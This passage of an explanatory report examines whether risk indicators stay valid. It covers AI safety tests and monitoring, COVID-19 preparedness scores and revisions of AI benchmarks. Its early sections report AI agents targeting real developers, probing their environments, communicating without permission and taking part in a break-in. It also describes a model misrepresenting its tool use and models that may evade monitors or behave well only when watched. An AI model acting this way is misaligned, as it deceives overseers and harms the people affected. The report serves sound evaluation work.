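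The institute was itself relying on an outdated judgement, made for earlier models, that open internet access was acceptable. It admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. General security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began. The institute contained the incident within about an hour and has since searched roughly 40,000 older test records for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

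It also can't establish when the agents understood that their actions were real. If they believed they were in an exercise, the incident may overstate how badly they would behave in ordinary work. If they knew their actions were real, the incident is much more worrying. Bad results, like good ones, are therefore harder to interpret when agents may think they are being tested.

### When tests did change a decision

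Testing before release was still useful in these cases. The behaviour appeared during tests, before the unreleased OpenAI model had any customers. It didn't show up in the scores, but the records were detailed enough for investigators to find and reconstruct it.

The break-in during the July tests also led OpenAI to pause reward-based training of the latest models it intended to release. In late August, it was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind while it used smaller runs to assess how models behave. It was also delaying the release of its Astra model while it re-evaluated its safety practices, according to Axios. Because these steps followed a break-in rather than a bad score, they don't show that OpenAI would have acted on its test results alone.

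### Testing earlier and watching for longer

Developers can start measuring during training. OpenAI reviewed the training of the model behind the Hugging Face incident and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and communicated without permission. Repeated checks could have revealed this increase before training finished, whereas a test at the end would have given only one reading. Training had also rewarded some of this behaviour, and developers can correct such behaviour more easily if they notice it early.

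A developer can also release a model to a few people first, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. This tests the model in real conditions while limiting the damage, but a small trial provides little evidence about rare failures. If 1,000 long sessions pass without a serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper 95% confidence limit), or 3,000 serious failures in a million sessions. A trial inside the company also provides little evidence about deliberate misuse, because few employees are likely to be criminals.

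Monitoring after release covers real users and their tasks, including tasks nobody thought to test. In principle, it also works for a model that keeps learning. Since the incident, OpenAI has required monitoring of its most capable models when they use tools in training and tests. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule addresses the failure of 27 June, when the test continued even though the monitoring tool had worked.

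Monitors have their own weaknesses. Many of them read a model's written reasoning, which Anthropic describes as denser and harder to interpret in Mythos 5 than in earlier models. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that if developers train a model against whatever its monitors catch, it may learn to avoid detection. The same could happen with tests built from past incidents. A model might learn to behave well only when it expects to be watched, and its results on those tests would improve whether or not it also behaved better unobserved.

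## How can one tell that an indicator has stopped tracking risk?

In October 2019, shortly before COVID-19 appeared, the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on how well prepared they were for an epidemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed the index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are based on public information about things like laboratories, emergency plans and hospitals. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

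Both countries then had high death rates in the first months of the pandemic, and many researchers concluded that the index didn't work, but this is still not settled.

### Did the preparedness index get COVID-19 backwards?

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, compared countries' scores with the COVID-19 deaths they reported per million people in the first half of 2020. Countries rated better prepared tended to report more deaths (correlation 0.31). After the researchers adjusted for the share of people aged 65 and over, the index no longer predicted deaths. Each additional percentage point in that share was associated with about 10% more deaths.

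Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, made two changes. They replaced reported COVID-19 deaths with excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above what one would expect in normal times. A country can record these without testing anyone for the virus. They then adjusted for age by calculating

comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group died of COVID-19 at the US rate

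In an invented example, two countries have a million people each. The older one has 1,920 excess deaths and the younger one 1,570, so the older one looks worse. But at US rates, the older country would have had 2,400 deaths and the younger one only 785. The ratios of actual to expected deaths are 0.8 and 2.0, so the younger country did much worse for its age structure.

Across 183 countries, the correlation between the index and excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 was 0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it. After also adjusting for national income, the ratio was 0.21 lower for every 5 extra points on the index. Ledesma and colleagues mainly used the 2021 edition, which came out during the pandemic, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

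The finding depends on whose estimates of excess deaths one uses. Ledesma's team used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research institute in Seattle. When they switched to estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*, the link disappeared. In countries that score below 40 on the index, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Few of these countries have reliable death records, so all three groups rely on statistical models to estimate the missing data.

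Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two models rely too much on reported COVID-19 deaths, which poor countries undercount. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that IHME's higher figures are right. Several of the researchers also work for NTI, which helps produce the index.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, a cross-country analysis, estimates that a 10% higher preparedness index score went with a reported death rate 1.03 times as high 300 days after a country's first case. Correcting for undercounting lowers this ratio to 0.93, and also adjusting for age lowers it to 0.90. All three estimates are uncertain enough that the true ratio could be 1, meaning no link. Better-prepared countries also counted infections and deaths more completely, so a high score could go with a higher death count even if no more people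 died.

The date of measurement also matters. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) calculated the correlation four times as the pandemic went on. He used reported deaths without adjusting for age, but only in 20 European countries with roughly similar populations.

| Deaths counted up to | Correlation between index and deaths per person |
|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | +0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
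| Mid-2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

The index would have seemed worse than useless to a researcher who stopped in mid-2020, but a good guide to one who waited until the end of 2021. Goldschmidt also found that income per person predicted excess deaths slightly better than the index did (−0.71 against −0.69 in mid-2021), so an indicator can track a risk and still add little to what people already know.

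The index was less closely correlated with age-adjusted excess deaths on islands than elsewhere. The correlation was −0.53 among 145 places that are not islands and −0.17 among 49 islands, which is too weak to distinguish from zero. Several islands with low scores kept the virus out by closing their borders, which counted for little in the index. These death estimates come from the research programme that IHME coordinates, so they don't settle the disagreement with the WHO's estimates.

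### What was the score supposed to do?

Some defenders of preparedness scores reply that the scores were never meant to forecast deaths. Ledesma and colleagues call the index an inventory of each country's resources and plans, not a predictive model. Haider and colleagues note that the Joint External Evaluation, a similar assessment used by the WHO, is meant to help countries measure their own progress. Such a score is useful if it shows a health ministry that it has no laboratory able to identify a new virus, whatever happens to the death rate. A good response may require that laboratory, but it also depends on leaders and on whether people trust them.

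This defence is sound for ministries that use the score to find gaps, but not for anyone who read the American score of 83.5 as a sign that the United States would cope well. The index can still be tested. If the listed capacities are necessary, countries that lack them should usually do badly in an epidemic, and reviews afterwards should find that the gaps the index listed were among those that caused trouble.

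Someone who tests an indicator should decide in advance which outcome counts, what to adjust for and which use of the indicator they are judging. Otherwise they could choose whichever combination gives the result they want.

### Re-estimating the link in rolling windows

The most direct check is to keep measuring how the indicator relates to the outcome, using only recent data.

1. Choose an outcome and a delay, such as deaths three weeks after hospital admissions.
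2. Match the indicator with the outcome for a recent period, such as the last eight weeks.
3. Calculate whatever the decision depends on. For a level, that is the ratio of outcome to indicator. For a ranking, it is the rank correlation, and for a threshold, the numbers of missed and false alarms.
4. Move the window forward, repeat the calculation, and investigate if the result leaves a range agreed beforehand.

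The adaptive COVID-19 thresholds relied on a calculation like this every week. An agency that prefers a fixed threshold can still use the calculation to tell when the threshold has become outdated.

A running total hides recent changes that a shorter window would show. Suppose a country reports 10,000 cases a month, and 15 people die per 1,000 cases for ten months, then 5 per 1,000 for the next two. The total for the year gives 13.3 deaths per 1,000 cases, which looks like a small decline, while a window covering the last two months gives 5. Goldschmidt's correlations use running totals, so even his last figure includes the deaths of early 2020.

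Short windows contain too little data to estimate a correlation precisely. With only 20 countries, a correlation of 0.52 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.78. A fall from 0.5 to 0.2 could therefore easily be chance, though a swing from +0.52 to −0.55 is much harder to explain that way.

A successful warning can also look like a mistake. If admissions predict 100 deaths, and the town responds by protecting its care homes so that only 40 people die, the indicator will seem to have lost its link with mortality. Officials should record what people did after each warning and compare places that responded differently, although those places may differ in other ways.

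One measurement after an AI system's release is not enough to tell whether an indicator still tracks risk. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared safety tests with real ChatGPT conversations and found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than between that model and its successor. OpenAI changed the models' instructions while they were in service, which may explain some of the variation.

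### Adding a measure that fails for a different reason

Rolling windows require outcome data, which may arrive late or never. A second indicator can give an earlier warning if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Suppose each of two indicators has a 20% chance of missing a real deterioration. Both will miss it only 4% of the time if their failures are independent, but 20% of the time if they always fail together, which is no better than using one indicator.

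Wastewater is a good check on COVID-19 case counts because infected people shed the virus whether or not they take a test. If reported cases fall by 70% while the amount of virus in sewage stays level, laboratories are probably detecting a smaller share of infections. Rain dilutes wastewater, some homes aren't connected to a sewer, and a new variant may change how much virus each person sheds, but none of these problems depends on how many people get tested.

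The second measure also has to cover the people the first one misses, which Borno's sewage tests for polio failed to do.

Where governments register nearly every death, excess deaths can be used to check reported deaths, just as wastewater can be used to check case counts. Elsewhere, excess deaths are mostly estimated by models, and a small direct study may be more useful than another model. Ledesma and colleagues cite a study in Zambia that tested people after death and found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the country had reported.

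### Comparing the test with a sample of real use

A developer can check for distribution shift by sorting a random sample of real conversations into the test's categories and comparing the shares. This could show, for example, that agent tasks have grown from 5% to 40% of use. But it would miss differences within a category, such as test prompts that are shorter or blunter than real ones.

A broader method is to mix test cases with real ones and see whether a judge can tell them apart. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real conversations. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the records from each group of ordinary tests as tests, and 5.4% of the real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. When GPT-5.2 wrote a new last reply to real conversations in a simulation, it labelled 5.1% of them as tests,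 about the same as for the unaltered conversations.

A difference that a judge can spot may have no effect on safety, so a high score doesn't prove that a test is misleading. But the developer then needs some other reason to think that results carry over, especially if models behave differently when they recognise a test.

Agents are harder to test realistically because their work depends on files, websites and other programs. OpenAI's researchers took about 120,000 coding sessions by the company's own staff and had an AI model imitate the responses of these outside systems. A judge, a version of GPT-5.4, saw the end of a real session beside a simulated one and had to choose the real one. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past responses and read-only access to some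 services, the judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A better judge might still notice differences.

### Would the indicator have flagged past incidents?

Investigators can also calculate what the indicator would have shown before known incidents. They should use only the information and the version of the indicator that existed at the time. OpenAI's monitor, for example, would have raised an alarm a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but only in a version improved after the incident.

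One of OpenAI's back-tests concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later had GPT-5.1 write replies to conversations from before its release, and an automated audit of these replies revealed the problem. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts would not have revealed it, because they cover only forbidden content, such as sexual material.

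The researchers describe this as limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. Their caution is justified, since a method that catches only 5% of new problems would still have a 5% chance of catching the only one it was tried on. Even if a method caught ten out of ten, its true catch rate could be as low as 74% at the usual 95% confidence level.

A back-test also needs to include ordinary periods, because an indicator that always warns will flag every incident. An indicator might flag 9 of the 10 weeks that preceded an incident, but also 300 of the 1,000 weeks that did not. Only 9 of its 309 warnings, about 3%, would be followed by an incident, and staff would probably soon ignore it.

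### Reading the failures and the surprisingly good results

Sometimes the quickest check is to look at individual cases. People tend to start with the failures, and OpenAI's audits of programming benchmarks found that faulty tests caused many of them. Successes need the same attention, because a pass that a model gets by cheating is counted as a success. If 5% of a model's passes are undeserved, someone who reads 60 randomly chosen passes has about a 95% chance of finding at least one undeserved pass.

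Unusually good results also deserve scrutiny. In mid-2020, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia were among the five countries in Goldschmidt's sample with the fewest COVID-19 deaths per person, but a year later they were among the five with the most. Goldschmidt compares such countries to castles that look well defended because nobody has seriously attacked them. Vietnam, which had a middling index score of 49.1, also won praise for its early response. It mostly recorded fewer than ten cases a day until April 2021, but by September it was recording more than 13,000.

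It is useful to ask whether a good result would have looked different if things were going badly. A country the virus has barely reached would have much the same low death count whether its health system was good or poor.

### What 10,000 trials without a failure can show

All these checks depend on having failures to count. If a system fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

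(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an evaluation finds no failures in 10,000 trials, the true failure rate could still be about 0.03%. At 100 million uses a day, that rate would mean about 30,000 failures daily.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
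| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, and the test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The real bound is often higher than the formula gives. If the 10,000 trials consist of 100 requests, each reworded 100 times, and the model responds the same way to every version of a request, there are only 100 independent trials and the bound is 3%. If the judge detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles. The formula also holds only if the trials resemble real use, which is in doubt when conditions change.

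It takes even more data to notice that a rare failure has become more common. Suppose the rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 100,000 conversations. A sample of 100,000 would contain about one failure before the change and two after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 10 million conversations, the counts would be about 100 and 200.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Evaluators can learn more from a small test by measuring how likely each prompt is to cause a failure. A model's answers vary, so a prompt it refuses in one attempt might produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this probability for every test prompt and use the highest values to predict failures across many more prompts.

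They convert each probability p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. For the most dangerous prompts, statistical theory suggests that the score increases in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In an invented example, it might give these values:

| Number of prompts | Chance that the most dangerous one produces a harmful answer |
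|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 3 |

The base-ten exponents are −4, −2, −1 and −0.5, so each tenfold increase in prompts halves the exponent. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would very probably have seen no harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues tried this mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, with prompts that asked for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. In a wider comparison of the most dangerous prompts, which included smaller tests, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of those cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The average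 error was a factor of about 50, so some were very large.

Accuracy to within a factor of ten is enough to distinguish a failure expected every day from one expected every few years. But these experiments had no real users. The 90,000 prompts came from the same source as the 900, and the simulated attackers didn't learn from their failures. In most of the experiments, the researchers measured the probability of a particular harmful phrase as a stand-in for useful instructions. The method accounts for the difference in scale between a test and real use, but not for a change in what people ask.

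### How accurate are forecasts from real conversations?

OpenAI's deployment simulation addresses that second problem by starting from recent conversations. It predicted the direction of most large changes and forecast a rate for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across three releases, these forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates and had a correlation of 0.91 with them on a logarithmic scale.

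That correlation overstates the simulation's accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and a forecast that repeated the previous rates could also score well. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Nobody knows beforehand which rates will change, so the simulation is more useful for warning of large changes than for measuring rates precisely.

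Williams and colleagues also worked out where the forecast errors came from. They had GPT-5.4 write new replies in conversations from its own deployment, then compared the failure rate with the real one. The users and the model were the same, so any gap had to come from differences between the simulator and ChatGPT. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. The worst forecast was wrong by a factor of 21, but with a perfect simulator the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

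Changes in what people asked therefore mattered less than the software around the model, at least over the months between these releases. The researchers warn against expecting the same when a model gains a major new ability. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, so those forecasts are more convincing than the ones for earlier models, although the researchers had updated their method after GPT-5.4's release.

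When WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 replaced recent ones, the average forecast error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts based on older data still picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, see public conversations as a way for governments and independent researchers to run such tests without a company's private records.

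The rare-event limit still applies to these simulations, so Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose one conversation in a thousand concerns dangerous chemistry, and every serious failure happens there. If a developer tests 100,000 of those conversations and finds 5 failures, the overall rate is

5 ÷ 100,000 × 1 ÷ 1,000 = 1 in 20 million

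An ordinary random sample would need about 100 million conversations to find as many. The shortcut works only if the developer knows where failures are likely, and past conversations are a poor guide to that when a new model can do things that earlier users had no reason to ask for.

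## How can an indicator be revised without losing comparison over time?

An indicator with a fixed definition goes out of date, but changing the definition breaks the comparison with earlier years. Suppose Bangladesh had added an arsenic limit to its definition of safe water, and coverage had fallen from 80% to 55% (the second figure is invented). Even with every pump still working, it would have looked on a graph as if a quarter of the population had lost their wells.

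Warnings from the adaptive COVID-19 thresholds stayed comparable over time because they always referred to the same death rate, even when the threshold changed from week to week. Most AI tests have no recorded outcome to refer back to, so their owners need another way to connect the old scale to the new one.

### Versions, overlap and a fixed core

At a minimum, an indicator's owner can number each version and print that number beside every score. This doesn't make the versions comparable, but it helps keep people from comparing them by accident. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR publishes its time horizons, shows versions 1.0 and 1.1 separately and includes a dated log of changes. Even so, its FAQ still gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which matches version 1.0, although version 1.1 put it at more than three and a half hours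 in January 2026.

Owners can also run the old and new versions side by side for a while. If Bangladesh had published coverage under both definitions for one year, readers would have known that the change in definition caused the 25-point drop. An aid agency that has to switch from household surveys to clinic records when the roads close can rarely run both. The overlap also has to happen while the old test still distinguishes between models. If every current model scores 100% on it, running it again gives no information about how the two scales relate.

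Another option is to keep some questions permanently and replace the rest. Suppose a test has 100 permanent questions and 200 that change every year. This year's best model gets 60% on both parts. Next year's gets 60% on the permanent questions and 45% on the new ones, so the new questions are probably harder and the model is probably no worse. But the permanent questions go out of date like any fixed test, and if they leak into training data, the new questions will look harder than they are. A small permanent set also gives imprecise scores. A score of 60% on 100 questions could be off by about 10 points.

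Linking is the statistical term for converting scores from one test to the scale of another. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that linking requires anchors, usually questions that appear in both tests or people who took both. AI models make convenient anchors because a model can take two tests on the same day, whereas few schoolchildren could sit every version of an exam.

### A linking example

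Model A took only the old test and model C took only the new one. Model B took both.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | |
| Model B | 90% | 50% |
| Model C | ? | 70% |

Comparing C with A requires an estimate of what C would have scored on the old test. B scored 90% on the old test and 50% on the new one, but adding that 40-point difference to C's 70% would give 110%. Using odds avoids this problem. B's odds of a correct answer are 9 to 1 on the old test and 1 to 1 on the new one, so they are nine times as high on the old test. C's odds on the new test are 7 to 3, and multiplying them by nine gives 21 to 1, which is an estimated old-test score of about 95.5%.

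Adding the difference in log-odds is the same calculation, because adding logarithms multiplies the numbers:

log-odds of C on the old test = ln(7/3) + [ln(9) − ln(1)] = ln(21)

The estimate of 95.5% depends on several assumptions:

- The factor of nine applies to every model. Suppose model D also took both tests and scored 75% on the old one and 10% on the new one. A factor of nine would predict 50% for D on the old test, so the assumption fails. Between D and B, the odds rise ninefold on the new test but only threefold on the old one. If old odds grow with the square root of new odds, C would score about 93.2%.
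- B earned its old score. If B had seen some of the old questions in training and would otherwise have scored 80%, the factor would be four, and C's estimate would fall to about 90%.
- The tests are long enough. With 100 questions in each, random error alone gives a 95% interval for C of roughly 90% to 98%.
- Both tests measure the same ability. If the new one adds agent tasks and B happens to be poor at them, the link will make every other model look better on the old scale than it is.

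Comparing B with C doesn't depend on any of this, since both took the new test.

### How well do real links hold?

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tested whether a single factor could convert old values to new ones in two real revisions. Seven models had time horizons from both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's measure. Costa fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the new horizons against those of the old. A slope of 1 would mean that one factor converts every horizon. The slope was 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). At that slope, two models whose horizons differ tenfold in the old version would differ about 16-fold in the new one.

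Costa also compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 on the log-odds scale, so adding a constant worked well there, compared with 1.31 for raw percentages. This supports using log-odds, but the interval around 0.98 runs from 0.79 to 1.16, and MMLU-Pro also changed the number of answer options and how much reasoning the questions require.

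Six or seven models are too few to check a link closely. Costa calculates that they would reliably reveal only departures of about 25% from a slope of 1, and that detecting a 10% departure would take roughly 23 to 31 models. These numbers assume that future data would be about as noisy and spread out as existing data. At present, the link usually depends on whichever models happened to be run on both tests. Costa recommends choosing the linking models deliberately, from different developers and from across the range of old scores.

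### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI links dozens of benchmarks at once. Its Capabilities Index uses an approach from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places the abilities of models and the difficulties of benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three sets of numbers together from a table of models' benchmark scores. No model needs to have been tested on every benchmark, as long as enough of the benchmarks have tested models in common.

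Each benchmark has its own slope, α, so the index doesn't apply one factor to all of them. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, for example, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model with an index of 150 should therefore score about 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML.

Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its index, but these anchors are arbitrary and Epoch may revisit them, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, changing them would alter every published number, but a gap twice as large as another would still be twice as large. New data matter more, because Epoch recalculates the whole index when results arrive, so a model's index can change slightly even if nobody has retested it. This keeps old results on the current scale, but anyone quoting an index needs to give the date.

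According to the website AIGazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method*, Epoch also changed the scoring rule. The index now takes each model's best result across all settings, where it used to score different settings separately. A change like this can raise scores more for models tested in many settings than for models with only one result.

A bigger worry is that one scale may not fit all abilities. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads the general index with 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scores 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but on the software engineering version it scores 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Claude models generally do better at software and worse at mathematics than their overall index suggests. If Epoch replaced mathematics benchmarks with software ones, Claude models would probably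 rise in the index without having improved. The forum post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to solve this by scoring each model on four abilities. That would track such differences better, but it would no longer give one number to follow over time.

It is also uncertain how well the method will work once its current benchmarks saturate. A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* objected that the index left out pre-2023 models and suggested adding older, saturated benchmarks to extend the series backwards. If the links worked across that earlier change of benchmarks, there would be more reason to trust them across the next one.

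### Correcting FrontierMath

Epoch also had to repair one of its own benchmarks. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review with the help of AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected set followed on 12 June, after human review. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists what changed:

| | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
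|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4, the hardest problems | 12 | 7 | 43 |

The FrontierMath v2 audit changed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. Epoch kept the old version available and recalculated scores for some, but not all, notable models. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcement, says that scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar. Rankings can stay similar even after a large correction if the errors had lowered every model's score by about the same amount.

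The rise on Tier 4 from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026 compares a score on the old version with one on the corrected version, but most of it has to come from better models. Epoch scores models on the private problems, and the new version has 41 of them. A score of about 5% on the old set is two or three problems. Even if that model had also solved all 12 of the problems that Epoch later corrected, it would have at most 15 out of 41, or 37%. The same reasoning wouldn't settle a comparison between two models a few points apart, so both would have to be tested on the same version.

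### METR's two revisions

METR changed its tasks in January 2026 and its calculations in March. In the January revision, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks, added 73 and updated 53, leaving 102 unchanged. This is close to a fixed core with changing items, although METR didn't plan it that way. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest.

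METR also replaced the software that runs the tests. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. The table shows the 50% time horizons, in minutes, for three of these models.

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 320 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 121 |
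| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 60 |

For Opus 4.5 and o3, the new software lowered the horizon, but the new tasks raised it by more. Without the middle column, METR would have underestimated how much the new tasks changed the results. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each figure, but changing one thing at a time is a good method because it shows which change matters.

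METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models. Of the other 19, some were no longer publicly available, some needed major changes to the software around them, and some were too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. For the full trend since 2019, METR used the old figures for the earliest models and the new ones for the rest. This combined series had almost exactly the same doubling time as before, about 196 days.

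The revision did change the trend since 2023, from horizons doubling every 165 days to every 131 days. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. Part of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the revision. METR still prefers the new set, mainly because the additional long tasks give more precise estimates for strong models.

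METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the March revision. The procedure that fits each model's success curve contained a penalty on steepness, which made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons came out too high. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR's data file gave Opus 4.5 about 4.9 hours in October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, compared with 5.3 hours in January.

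METR could refit every model this time because it had kept the results of each attempt. It didn't need access to the models again, so it could include any that their developers had withdrawn.

Near the top of the scale, even small changes to the tasks can have large effects. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5% to 10%, but it cuts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7. A handful of machine-learning tasks accounts for almost all of that drop. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is good at tasks of this type. If METR had taken the sensible precaution of retiring its public tasks to prevent contamination, the best model of the time would have appeared to lose 40% of its ability.

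### AIR-BENCH Live: a benchmark that renews itself

METR and Epoch revised their tests by hand. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) describes a safety benchmark that is largely updated by AI models. Its predecessor, AIR-BENCH 2024, sorted harmful requests into 314 categories taken from government regulations and company policies. (Yu and colleagues used its refusal rates in their comparison with real chatbot conversations.) New laws have since covered harms outside those categories, and newer models may have learned to refuse the benchmark's prompts.

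The update has three stages:

1. *Finding new rules.* A program searches 16 government and policy sources, including the US Congress, the EU's AI Office and China's internet regulator. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, picks out relevant clauses and translates them into English. Filters discard procedural text and keep clauses that name a harm someone could test, and then a person reviews the rest.
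2. *Updating the categories.* The model splits each clause into separate risks and compares them with the existing categories. It either matches a risk to a category or proposes a new one. A further check looks for duplicates elsewhere in the list, and a person can review the result.
3. *Writing prompts.* For each category, old or new, GPT-5.4-mini writes eight requests in the voices of randomly chosen invented people. The larger GPT-5.4 criticises them, and the smaller model rewrites them once or twice. A person picks the best five, or the program takes the first five. The program also makes versions that begin with an appeal to authority, a simple jailbreak, and translates the prompts into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese.

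The first update added 21 categories from 31 clauses, bringing the total to 335. The new categories include the theft of model weights, autonomous cyberattacks, fake media in elections and violations of children's privacy. The United States supplied 17 of the clauses and China 6.

Naphade then tested 14 models on 2,680 prompts. GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive reply and 0 for full compliance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00, but only because a filter blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The other models scored from 0.17 (Mistral Large) to 0.89 (Claude Haiku 4.5). Many models scored below 0.10 on requests about automated decisions or advice in heavily regulated fields. Most models scored slightly lower when the other languages were included.

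To compare the new prompts with the old ones, Naphade ran both sets in English on all 14 models with the same judge. The new prompts lowered scores by 0.06 on average, but the effect varied widely, as these six models show.

| Model | 2024 prompts | New prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | −0.19 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
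| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | −0.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | +0.03 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

Kimi K2 drops from fourth place among the 14 models to ninth. No single conversion can link the two versions. If a new model scores 0.60 on the new prompts, the odds method converts this to about 0.80 on the old scale with Kimi K2 as the anchor, but 0.57 with Llama 3.3. Prompts for the 21 added categories make up only 6% of the set, so they can't explain drops as large as Kimi K2's.

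Naphade says that the largest drops are among the more compliant models. But Mistral Large, by far the most compliant, fell by only half as much as DeepSeek V3.2, and Kimi K2 looked fairly safe on the old prompts. Some models may instead have learned to refuse requests worded like the old prompts, which would be a good reason to renew the prompts.

### Does automatic renewal cause its own drift?

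Changing the models that write the prompts or judge the answers can make scores harder to compare over time, because those models are part of the measuring instrument. A different prompt-writing model may change the prompts' style and difficulty even if the laws stay the same. Costa cites research in which replacing an AI judge changed the scores of the same answers. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are partial replies worth 0.5 each, and a new judge marks half of them as full compliance, worth 0. The score would fall by 0.05, almost as much as the average effect of all the new prompts in AIR-BENCH Live.

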